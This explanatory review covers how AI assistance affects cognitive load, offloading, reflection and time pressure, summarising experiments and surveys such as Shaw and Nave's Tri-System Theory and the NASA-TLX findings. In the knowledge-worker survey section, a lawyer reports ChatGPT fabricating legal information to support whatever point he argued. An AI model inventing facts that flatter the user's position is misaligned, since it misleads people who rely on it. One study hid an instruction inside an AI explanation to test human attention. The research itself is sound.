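# AI assistance, mental effort and reflection under time pressure

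## What do cognitive load, offloading and reflection mean, and how are they measured?

Psychologists and computer scientists study how help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system affects people's own thinking during a task. An assistant that supplies an answer may leave its user with less to think about, but the answer may also prompt thought by giving the user something to examine. The time available may determine which happens.

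An office worker has to recommend one of two suppliers in a report. She asks a chatbot which will be cheaper over three years, and it returns a name, a total for each supplier and a short explanation. If the report is due in ten minutes, she may paste the answer in and send it, but if it is due in an hour, she may wonder whether the totals include delivery, find that they do not, and ask again. The chatbot does the same initial work in both cases, so researchers need several concepts, and a way to measure each, to describe what she does differently.

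### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory at a given moment. Working memory holds the information a person is using, and it can hold only a little new information for a short time. But a person can bring a large, organised body of familiar information back from long-term memory as a single unit. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) illustrates this with reading. A fluent reader takes in a long English word as one element, while someone still learning to read has to handle many squiggles and the relations between them. The load therefore depends on the person as well as the task.

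John Sweller, an educational psychologist, developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to work out how teaching should account for the limits of working memory. It distinguishes intrinsic, extraneous and germane load.

Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, meaning the number of elements a person must consider together. Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues (2018), in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, compare two tasks for a student of French. Learning 50 words from a list is hard work but has a low intrinsic load, since the student can learn that *chat* means cat without thinking about *chien*. Writing a few sentences with those words has a high intrinsic load, because genders, articles, plurals and verb endings depend on one another.

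Extraneous load comes from how a task is presented. *Translating the learning sciences into practice*, a primer for medical educators, gives the example of confusing directions from an instructor. An office worker might face it when prices are scattered over three spreadsheets. Germane load is the working memory a person devotes to the material itself, for example to connect one journal article to others.

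Sweller and his co-authors have changed their minds about germane load. In 1998 they treated it as part of total cognitive load and thought it replaced extraneous load when extraneous load fell. Total load should then have stayed the same when teaching materials improved, but numerous experiments found that it dropped. They now hold that total load consists only of intrinsic and extraneous load, and that "germane" describes the use of working memory for the material rather than for distractions.

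Whether a fall in load is good or bad therefore depends on which kind of load fell. If the chatbot merges three price lists into one table, extraneous load drops and the worker has more capacity left for comparing suppliers. According to the theory, intrinsic load changes only when the person learns more or the task itself changes. A chatbot can change the task, for example by taking the costs one at a time, and this may make manageable a comparison that would have been too much for a beginner. If the chatbot also does the comparing, the worker no longer relates price to volume and delivery terms herself, which is the processing that would have taught her how to compare suppliers. A manager who needs one report may not care about this loss, but it could defeat the purpose of the exercise for a trainee.

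A ready-made answer does not always harm learning. One of the best-supported findings of cognitive load research is that novices often learn more by studying a fully worked solution than by solving the same problem themselves. But they have to study the solution, and learners sometimes only skim it. Sweller and colleagues report that prompting learners to explain the steps to themselves can help, provided the total load stays within their capacity.

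### Offloading, reflection and reliance

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to do part of a task's mental work, as the worker does when she asks the chatbot for totals. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding by changing what a person has to process. Examples in the paper include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

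Reflection means deliberately examining an answer, one's own or the AI's, before accepting it. Reliance is how much a person uses an AI's output in place of their own work, whether or not the output is right. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong.

Lower load and more reflection can occur together. The worker with an hour offloads the arithmetic to the chatbot, which lowers her load and frees her attention for a question about delivery costs that she might never have reached while adding up columns by hand. She still relies on the chatbot for all the sums. The worker with ten minutes offloads the same arithmetic and her load falls by the same amount, but she overrelies on the chatbot because she doesn't examine its answer, and the totals leave out delivery.

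Some researchers use "offloading" more narrowly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use it only for cases where people keep reasoning for themselves, and call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The broad sense is more practical for comparing experiments, because it is much easier to record that someone consulted an AI than to find out what they were thinking.

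### Fast and slow thinking

Much of the research on reflection builds on dual-process theories, which divide thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and effortful and relies heavily on working memory. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) illustrates System 1 with recognising one's maths teacher at the classroom door, and System 2 with finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator. The division is a simplification and has critics, but it underlies the best-known test of reflection.

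Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test has three items, each designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the most famous one, test-takers must work out the price of a ball that is $1.00 cheaper than a bat, given that the pair costs $1.10. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *b* cents, the bat costs *b* + 100 and the two together cost 2*b* + 100. Setting this equal to 110 gives *b* = 5.

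The algebra is easy, and Frederick gives good evidence that the hard part is resisting the first answer. People who got the item right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and nobody had crossed out 5 in favour of 10. Those who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 estimated 62 percent. Respondents did far better on a version with a less tempting wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Among 3,428 respondents, most of them American college students, a third got none of the three items right and 17 percent got all three.

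A correct answer still takes some arithmetic, so a low score can result from weak numeracy as well as a lack of reflection. The test is also so widely used that regular participants in online studies may remember the answers. Some researchers now use longer versions with less familiar items for this reason.

Frederick says the test measures an "ability or disposition". Psychologists measure the disposition alone with a separate questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Experiments on AI assistance often include a short form of four or five questions. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less and did better on items where it was wrong. Once people had consulted it, however, their need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed its advice.

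### What the measures capture and miss

The most common way to measure load is to ask people. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in 1988, after work at NASA that began with aviation. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed they felt), performance, effort and frustration. They then say which of the six mattered most, and the researcher computes a weighted average. Some researchers skip the weights and take a plain average. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveys 550 studies that used the index. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, has an entry titled *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), which lists the original paper as testing validity but reporting no measure of reliability.

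The total score is a poor guide in experiments with deadlines. Suppose one person rates mental demand at 90 and temporal demand at 30, and another gives the reverse, with everything else equal. Their unweighted averages are identical, though the first had a hard problem and the second had an easy problem and a tight deadline. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping the weighting step because it gives more insight into where workload comes from, at a reasonable burden to participants. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) review broader theoretical and methodological problems with measuring workload in research on human-computer interaction.

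Timing also affects ratings on a simpler scale that Sweller and colleagues discuss, where people rate their mental effort with a single number. When researchers compared one rating at the end of a phase with the average of ratings after each task, the single rating was always higher. Like most overall ratings, this scale cannot easily separate intrinsic from extraneous load, so a drop after people start using a chatbot could mean that the material is clearer or that they are engaging with it less.

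A secondary task measures cognitive load without asking participants to rate it. They do the main task alongside a simple one, such as pressing a key at every tone or tapping a rhythm with one foot. Slow reactions or irregular tapping indicate that the main task is using up working memory. Unlike a questionnaire at the end, this method tracks load as it happens, but the extra task adds load and may disrupt the main one. The method also does not show what kind of load is present. A worker who reacts slowly while reading a chatbot's reply may be checking it closely or struggling with bad prose. Different methods of measuring load do not always agree, and *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) examines this disagreement.

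Time spent is easy to record but is an unreliable sign of reflection, because confusion, typing and distraction also take time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) describe a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* offers a likely reason, finding that System 2 benefits from slower thinking combined with relevant knowledge. For example, more time looking at the totals may not help someone who doesn't know that suppliers charge for delivery.

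Researchers measure overreliance by planting errors in the AI's advice and counting how often people go along with them. In experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, participants used written rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. The overreliance score is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations for which the participant gave the same answer as the AI. It covers slightly more than following wrong advice, since an inferior medicine still treats the alien.

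The score records agreement but not its cause. If a chatbot wrongly says that the ball costs 10 cents, a person who would have said 10 cents anyway gets the same score as one who gave up a correct answer. Finding out how many errors the AI added requires a comparison with people who work unaided. The score also doesn't detect the opposite fault, rejecting good advice. A participant who rejects every recommendation, including the correct ones, gets a perfect score of zero.

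Quality of reasoning is the measure closest to what most people mean by thinking. Researchers can ask people to justify their answers, then grade the justifications for relevance, use of evidence and treatment of counterarguments. This identifies people who reach the right answer for a bad reason, which the other measures don't detect. But grading is slow, and graders can disagree. When a chatbot is available, graders also may not know whose reasoning they are grading. A good paragraph about delivery costs isn't evidence of reflection if the worker pasted it in.

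### How experiments impose time pressure

Time pressure means knowing that one has less time for a task than one would normally take. Experimenters usually create it with a visible clock, but the clocks differ a good deal.

Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds for each reasoning problem and counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer. A participant who ran out of time while typing a careful question to the chatbot scored the same as one who gave the tempting wrong answer. Swaroop and colleagues used softer limits. One timer counted down the whole session, in blocks of 5 minutes in their first experiment and a single block of 20 minutes in their second. Another showed a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. It turned orange with 10 seconds left, then red as it went into negative numbers, but participants could carry on. This second timer was meant to spread the pressure evenly, because a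 total limit alone might have left people relaxed at the start and frantic at the end. Some participants made a first decision unaided, then saw the AI's recommendation and had a further 20 seconds to revise, an arrangement known as AI-after.

Studies that report "time pressure" can apply quite different amounts of it, and a timer on the screen may not make people feel hurried. One direct check is the temporal demand rating of the NASA-TLX, but researchers more often look for a change in behaviour. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot unavailable for one problem, at a random point. People under time pressure solved it 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for people without a timer, so the deadline impaired unaided thinking. With the softer timers in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, the small group that worked without AI sped up from 63 to 41 seconds per puzzle, and its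 accuracy hardly changed.

It is also unclear how a deadline affects thinking. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, gave 598 people a six-item version of the test with no limit, with 30 seconds per item, or with a forced wait of one minute before they could answer. Nearly 95 percent of those with the 30-second limit kept to it. They gave fewer correct answers than people with no limit, although the drop fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers compared totals per person instead of single answers. Rushed people were no more likely to give the tempting answer, such as 10 cents, but were more likely to give some other wrong one. The deadline seems to have disrupted deliberation without making people more intuitive, though Bilancini and colleagues also consider it possible that the tempting answers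 are a poor measure of intuition.

Time pressure can also affect people after the time limit is removed. Swaroop and colleagues first had each participant alternate between timed and untimed blocks, and found that people who had completed a timed block kept working at the faster pace without timers. An untimed block that follows a timed one is therefore a poor baseline. For their second experiment, they assigned each of 316 participants to work either with timers throughout or with none.

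## Why might AI make people think less, or think more?

In dual-process theories, a quick answer usually comes to mind first, and slower thinking starts only if something seems wrong with it. *Thinking Twice* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots and describes a stage at which people may or may not notice a conflict between possible answers. If they don't notice one, they keep the quick answer. If they do, they may set their first answer aside and consider alternatives, or they may put the extra effort into justifying that first answer. Much of the disagreement about how AI affects thinking concerns what a ready-made answer does at this stage.

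### How a ready answer could prevent thought

Suppose the office worker asks the chatbot which supplier is cheaper before she has looked at the prices. She has no answer of her own that the reply could conflict with, and its clear, confident wording gives her no reason to doubt it. She therefore sends the report without deliberating.

People think less about information that is fluent, or easy to take in. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on this, including an experiment in which people judged answers as more correct simply because they appeared sooner after the problem. Greater confidence in turn leads people to think for less time and change their minds less often. Tankelevitch and colleagues extend these findings to chatbots by analogy and call for experiments to test whether they apply.

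Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, offer more direct evidence. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a later experiment that displayed the advice automatically, the share of questions declined fell from 35 percent to 1 percent. One experiment also measured confidence, which rose on average from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

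Among people whose pay did not depend on accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 percent to 9.2 percent. Some participants must have lost a correct answer they knew or could have reached, because the share would not have fallen if the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues find the rise in confidence surprising, because advice that contradicts a tentative belief normally makes people less sure. But they did not ask participants for an answer before showing the advice, and many may not have formed one.

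If AI does reduce thinking in this way, people who use it should finish sooner and rarely overrule it. Shaw and Nave also expect them to give shorter justifications and to feel confident even when they are wrong. Their accuracy should rise and fall with the AI's.

### Three ways AI could prompt more thought

AI may free mental capacity for the harder parts of a task, as it did for the worker who went on to ask about delivery costs. If so, the parts people still do themselves should get better, and total effort need not fall much. But people may use that capacity for something else. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw suggests that people might use the time they save to make music or write. That might be good for them, but they would still think less about the task.

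AI can also prompt deliberation by creating a conflict with what someone already thinks. If the worker has already estimated that one supplier is cheaper and the chatbot names the other, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. *Thinking Twice* makes this argument, though it acknowledges that she may use the second look only to defend her estimate. If so, we would expect people to think longer when the AI disagrees with them and less when it agrees, even if they and the AI are both wrong.

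In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. As expected, they spent less time on the final choice when the AI agreed with them, about 46 percent less with other factors held constant. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the opposite answer in one of the AI's explanations. The AI's suggestion in that case matched everyone's first choice, and 87 percent of those who saw the explanation missed the instruction. The study did not run the same test with an explanation that disagreed with people, so it is unclear how many would have read that one properly.

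As in the clinical annotation study, more time did not mean better decisions. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the hard cases. Switching to the AI's answer also doesn't show a lack of thought. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, those who took longer after seeing the advice were more likely to revise, and revised by more.

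Lastly, using AI itself takes thought. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that chatbots demand a lot of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's thinking. They compare the user to a manager delegating to a team, who has to know what she wants, break it into tasks she can explain, judge what comes back and decide whether delegating was worthwhile. Someone writing to a senior colleague may adopt the right tone without thinking, but may have to describe that tone to get the same email from a chatbot. She then has to decide whether the draft is good, and whether she knows enough to tell, so her work shifts from producing material to evaluating it.

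Metacognitive demand is only one source of cognitive load. Typing a prompt, for example, takes more effort than speaking it but does not require much more self-knowledge. On this account, people should report more mental effort when they have to specify and check complicated work, and less when an assistant offers suggestions without being prompted.

However, people may not do the thinking that AI demands of them. Tankelevitch and colleagues themselves cite reports of programmers who only "eyeball" AI output, and research on problem solving in which people settled for answers they were less sure of the longer a problem took. If evaluation works the same way, a long AI-generated report could get less scrutiny than a short one. People may also spend the extra thought on the chatbot instead of the task. In a study of AI-assisted writing that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe, giving explicit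 instructions pulled writers' attention away from their story or argument and towards the system.

### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave try to account for both possibilities with their Tri-System Theory. It adds AI to intuition and deliberation as System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain. They describe six routes from a problem to an answer. Four matter most here, and the bat-and-ball puzzle can illustrate each.

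| Route | Order of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Intuition, then doubt, then deliberation | A person thinks of 10 cents, doubts it and works out 5 cents |
| Offloading | Own reasoning, then AI, then own reasoning | She sets up the equation, asks the chatbot to solve it and checks that the prices add up |
| Surrender | Brief intuition, then AI | She reads the puzzle, asks the chatbot and enters its answer unchecked |
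| Autopilot | AI only | She pastes in the puzzle without reading it and copies the reply |

The other two are plain intuition and a mixed group. The mixed group includes checking the AI's answer before adopting it, and overruling the AI and finding reasons afterwards.

The theory allows AI to trigger deliberation as well as suppress it. Shaw and Nave expect people to think harder when an AI's output is ambiguous, contradicts something or violates their expectations. They expect surrender when the output is fluent and confident, particularly if the person is short of time, knows little about the subject, trusts AI or wants to avoid effort. The theory is useful for organizing these possibilities, but hard to refute because it can explain almost any result. Its prediction that surrender will be common whenever a fluent answer is easy to get would be easier to refute.

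Shimabukuro, in a critique written with help from the chatbot Claude, points out that Shaw and Nave test only two of the six routes. Their puzzles are also unsuited to studying autopilot, because they are meant to bring an intuitive answer to mind before anyone consults the AI.

It is also hard to tell surrender from offloading. Shaw and Nave looked at cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the chatbot as surrender, which happened in 73 percent of these cases, and overruling it with the correct answer as offloading. This method infers what people were thinking from their answers, so someone who checked the chatbot's answer but made a mistake while checking would count as having surrendered.

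The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, like 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, so they would often have matched the user's first thought and created little conflict to prompt deliberation. When the chatbot was right, it would often have contradicted the user's intuition, but users would have given the correct answer whether they reflected or accepted the chatbot's answer without reflecting. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people adopt wrong answers, but a weak test of whether disagreement makes them think.

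### Surrender, automation bias and sensible deference

Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading from surrender by who stays in charge. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a person with a calculator hands over a sum, whereas a person who surrenders hands over the decision without noticing. Offloading can lead to surrender. In the call that The Capitol Forum published, Shaw describes someone who finds AI reliable for coding and then trusts it on mental health, where its accuracy may be very different. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes a distinction that is easier to observe, between appropriate delegation and deference beyond what a system has demonstrated it can do.

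Surrender is harder to separate from automation bias, a much older idea from research on automated decision aids. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to give automated recommendations too much weight, verify them less and inherit their errors. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to specific errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which deliberate thinking stops. Shimabukuro objects that they never derive a prediction that distinguishes surrender from automation bias.

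The objection seems right for cases where the AI is wrong, since both tendencies lead a person to copy the error. But automation bias is by definition a fault, whereas people can also surrender to a correct answer. Shaw and Nave also suggest that people who surrender may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. Researchers could test this by asking participants afterwards where each answer came from. Higher confidence wouldn't be enough evidence, because people who knowingly relied on a trusted adviser would also feel more confident. Without such a test, surrender is best understood as a proposed explanation for automation bias in chatbot users rather than a separate phenomenon.

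Following an AI without scrutiny can also be sensible, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". If a person can't tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones, always copying it is better than ignoring it whenever the AI is right more often than the person would be alone. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) shows that refusing to defer can lower accuracy. Participants knew that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but one group followed it 4.5 percentage points less often than the other and substituted their own answers, which were right only about 25 percent of the time. Being 60 points less accurate in 4.5 percent of cases should lower overall accuracy by 2.7 points, which is exactly how much worse that group did.

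The same arithmetic makes Shaw and Nave's results look less bad. Their chatbot was right about half the time, and people without it solved 46 percent of the puzzles in the first experiment. People with access to it solved about 51 percent, averaged over the items where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong. They could have done much better by checking its answers, and checking the price of a ball takes only a few seconds. The comparison of *p* and *q* leaves out this third option.

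To delegate sensibly, people also need a reason to think the AI is the better source. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants could act only on what they knew, and the researchers mention no warning that the AI was unreliable in their account of the first four experiments. Participants who had good experiences with chatbots might reasonably have trusted one about films.

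A better argument that people use AI partly to save effort comes from an experiment in which some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those without the payments. If people had used the AI only because they thought it more accurate, a reward for accuracy would have given them no reason to use it less. Some were probably saving effort, although the payments may also have led them to look for answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. The drop was small, so most of the reliance could still have come from trust in the AI's accuracy.

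### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

People's accuracy could follow the AI's either because they sensibly defer to it or because they stop thinking, so this pattern alone can't distinguish the two. Planting errors in the AI's answers is more informative, provided that participants know enough to detect them. If AI stops people from thinking, they should miss errors that they would not have made alone. If it prompts them to think, they should do at least as well as people who work unaided.

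If people rely on AI selectively, that would also be evidence that they don't follow it blindly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on AI predictions more when these were correct than when they were wrong, especially if the prediction came without an explanation. This suggests some discernment, although some participants may have reached the correct answer without the AI. Recording people's answers before they see the AI's prediction helps to identify these cases, and lets researchers compare what people do when the AI agrees with them and when it doesn't. But it also makes people commit to an answer first, which removes the situation where AI seems most likely to stop them thinking.

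Researchers testing whether AI frees capacity for harder work have to find out how people use the time it saves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The fall in time alone could have reflected greater efficiency, but the loss of knowledge suggests that students did not use the saved time to understand the problems. However, students with a fixed set of problems have little reason to do more than finish it. A worker whose recommendation will affect her firm's costs has more to gain from using the spare time, so a fair test would also include open-ended tasks and measure the quality of the parts that people did themselves.

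## Does AI assistance reduce mental effort?

People usually report that work takes less effort with AI. But reported effort, working memory load and completion time can change independently, so a lower effort rating does not show that people worked faster or had less to keep in mind.

### Less effort in about the same time

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, randomly assigned 836 American adults to do everyday tasks alone or with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 24 tasks, each doable in under five minutes, included naming an Olympic medallist, explaining how to boil an egg and summarising an article. A hidden timer ran during each task, and afterwards participants answered five questions from the NASA-TLX on a seven-point scale.

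AI lowered the average workload rating by 0.61 points, and the drop was statistically significant on 15 of the 24 tasks. Completion time fell significantly on only three: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. AI saved an average of 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no significant difference to time on the easy ones. With about 68 people per group on each task, the experiment could have missed small time savings on the other 21.

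A second sample of 401 people read the task descriptions and predicted how long the work would take. They expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but a highly intelligent human helper to save only 17. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but people with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. The predictions were furthest off for a logic problem, where AI was expected to save over two minutes but added nearly two. GPT-4o tended to give long, difficult explanations of the problem, and participants spent most of their time reading them.

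Yu and colleagues call this the speedup illusion and suggest that people mistake a saving in effort for a saving in time. That is plausible, but the forecasters and the workers were mostly different people, so the experiment shows that people forecast poorly, not that they misjudge work they have just done. A follow-up, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing such misjudgments. Participants first had to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then did two easy ones with AI available. A little experience with AI did not correct the illusion. Those who had started with AI agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, and they chose AI for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone.

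In the follow-up, when the researchers assigned people to use AI, the workload rating again fell, from 2.36 to 1.74. But in the two studies where people could choose whether to use it, those who did reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99 in the first). People may turn to a chatbot when they find a task hard. The researchers also counted anyone who entered even one prompt as using AI, including someone who did the whole task and then asked the chatbot to check it.

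A survey comparing AI users with non-users could find that the users work harder even if AI makes each task easier for them, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Random assignment gives a better estimate of AI's effect on effort because it removes systematic differences between the groups.

Both papers measured mental load only through self-reports. The rating in the first experiment also included stress, so a participant who felt less anxious about her thank-you note could have given a lower rating without thinking any less about what to write.

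### More load, with no change in the ratings

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used a secondary task to measure mental load without relying on people's own judgement. Twenty computer science students read Java code while a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds. They had to press a button attached to their thumb at each vibration, and slower presses indicated a higher load.

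Each student read six pieces of code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of them, Google's chatbot Gemini was open on a second screen. After several minutes of reading, the students lost access to Gemini and had two to three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions about the code, which stayed visible. They then rated the workload and the difficulty of the task.

Reaction times were 11.2 percent longer in the AI condition. The gap was 12.7 percent during reading and 6.9 percent during the quiz, when nobody had AI. Typing prompts did not cause the gap, since the researchers excluded reactions recorded while students were typing. Yet the students' own ratings of workload and difficulty did not differ significantly between conditions. Their quiz scores did not differ significantly either, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

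Despite the paper's title, the students did not report that the work felt easier with AI. But their ratings do not rule out that they noticed the extra load. White and colleagues had 8,048 reaction times to analyse but only six questionnaires per student, so a modest difference in felt effort would have been much harder to detect. Students also filled in each questionnaire after a quiz taken without AI in both conditions, so they may have been rating the quiz as much as the reading.

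White and colleagues attribute the load to students having to write prompts, read the replies and compare them with what they had worked out, as well as understand the code. In their written comments, most students said they used Gemini's explanations as a guide and checked them against the code. For these students, slower reactions may have been a sign of the reflection that AI is supposed to prompt. Roughly a quarter read the explanations instead of the code. One of them complained of "excessive and incomprehensive writing" and thought they had missed vital information. The researchers did not compare these two groups' reaction times, so the experiment is good evidence of extra load but doesn't show whether the load was useful.

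It is also unclear why reactions stayed slow during the quiz. White and colleagues suggest that students who had used AI understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. Weaker understanding should also have lowered their scores, but students got full marks on about half of all quizzes, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Tiredness from the reading phase could also explain the slow reactions. Half the students had rarely or never used a chatbot for coding, so practice might reduce the effort of using AI, as might an assistant built into the code editor.

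### How work can feel easier while load rises

No one has shown both effects in the same people here. Yu and colleagues found lower load ratings but did not measure load in any other way, while White and colleagues found higher load and no change in ratings. Still, there are good reasons to think the two effects can occur together.

Load is the demand at a given moment, whereas people rate effort over a whole task. Suppose the office worker spends 20 minutes adding up prices by hand. The load is low for most of that time, but the job is long and dull. If she instead asks the chatbot for totals and spends four minutes checking them against three price lists, the load is higher because she has to keep the reply in mind while she searches the lists. She may still call the second job easier, and she may be right, because it was much shorter. This explanation fits the code experiment less well,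 since students had to spend at least two and a half minutes reading each piece of code with or without AI.

White and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people don't notice the attention they give to writing prompts, reading long replies and switching between screens. Chatbots are meant to feel effortless, and a questionnaire can record only what people notice. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

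The tasks also differed. GPT-4o could write the whole thank-you note if the participant simply asked for it, whereas Gemini could explain the code but students still had to take the quiz themselves. AI seems more likely to lower mental load when its output replaces work than when a person still has to do the work and also deal with the output.

### What knowledge workers report

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in a wide range of occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real examples of this use, including a nurse making a leaflet for patients with diabetes and a teacher making a picture about hand washing. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and whether six kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than they would have without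 AI. The six kinds come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification educators use to set learning goals.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem into parts | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% |

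*Shares of the examples to which each kind of thinking applied. In the rest, effort stayed about the same.*

The workers' comments help explain why evaluation is the exception. Many said AI found information quickly (111 people) or produced drafts and code for them (129). But 56 described extra work because the information could be wrong and needed checking, and 48 said they had to keep steering the AI. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws found that it made up information to support whatever point he was arguing, and that checking took valuable time. Another worker had to change generated code so much to fit his own that writing it himself would have taken less effort.

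Lee and colleagues describe this as a move from producing material to overseeing it, in which people spend less time gathering information and solving problems, and more time verifying information and fitting the AI's solution to their needs. The table supports a milder version, in which checking makes up a larger share of the remaining effort. People were still more than three times as likely to report that checking took less effort as to report that it took more.

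Lee and colleagues point out that people who report less effort might be doing the same thinking with better support, handing it over to the AI, or doing less of it. Some participants also seem to have confused the effort of critical thinking with the effort of the whole task. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59 percent, but there is no figure for similar tasks without AI. The survey also began by giving examples of critical thinking, which may have made people more likely to report it.

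Participants rated their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do each task on a five-point scale. With other factors held constant, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, so someone who would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of reporting it would have about a 43 percent chance. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30 percent higher odds. People who were more confident in the AI also reported less effort on every kind of thinking except applying knowledge, while those more confident in themselves reported more effort on applying knowledge and on evaluation.

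Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation. Trust may make people careless and expertise may make them careful, but people may also trust AI most on tasks where it rarely fails and there is little to check, or become confident in it because they never look for its mistakes. Self-confidence is also not the same as skill, though someone who knows the subject is better able to spot an error.

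When explaining why they had not thought critically, 44 of the 319 participants mentioned a lack of time. One was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job. He used AI to save time and didn't have "much room to ponder over the result". The quota was his reason both for using AI and for not checking it, so comparing him with someone who had no quota and no AI would not show whether the quota or the AI reduced his thinking.

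Forty-four participants mentioned time as an obstacle to checking the AI's answers, but more described trusting or relying on the AI (83), having trouble inspecting its answers, often because they didn't know the subject (58), or considering the task trivial (55). The 44 brought up time in their own words, and others may have been rushed without mentioning it. The count therefore doesn't show how many rushed workers skip checking.

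### AI note-taking in clinics

Randomised trials with clinicians avoid some of these problems, because they compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, while both groups do their own jobs over weeks or months. The trials tested AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which 238 outpatient physicians were assigned to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Those assigned Microsoft's DAX Copilot rated their task load 39.9 points lower than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 400, but did not spend significantly less time on notes. Those assigned Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes. They also rated their task load 31.7 points lower, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (95 percent confidence interval −63.8 to 0.4).

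The two estimates for task load are close and very imprecise, so we can't conclude that one product saves effort and the other saves time. However, the DAX result does show that physicians can report a lighter load without a detectable saving in time, as Yu and colleagues' participants did. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect on those visits may have been larger. But they knew whether they had a scribe, and those who hoped it would help may have given more favourable ratings.

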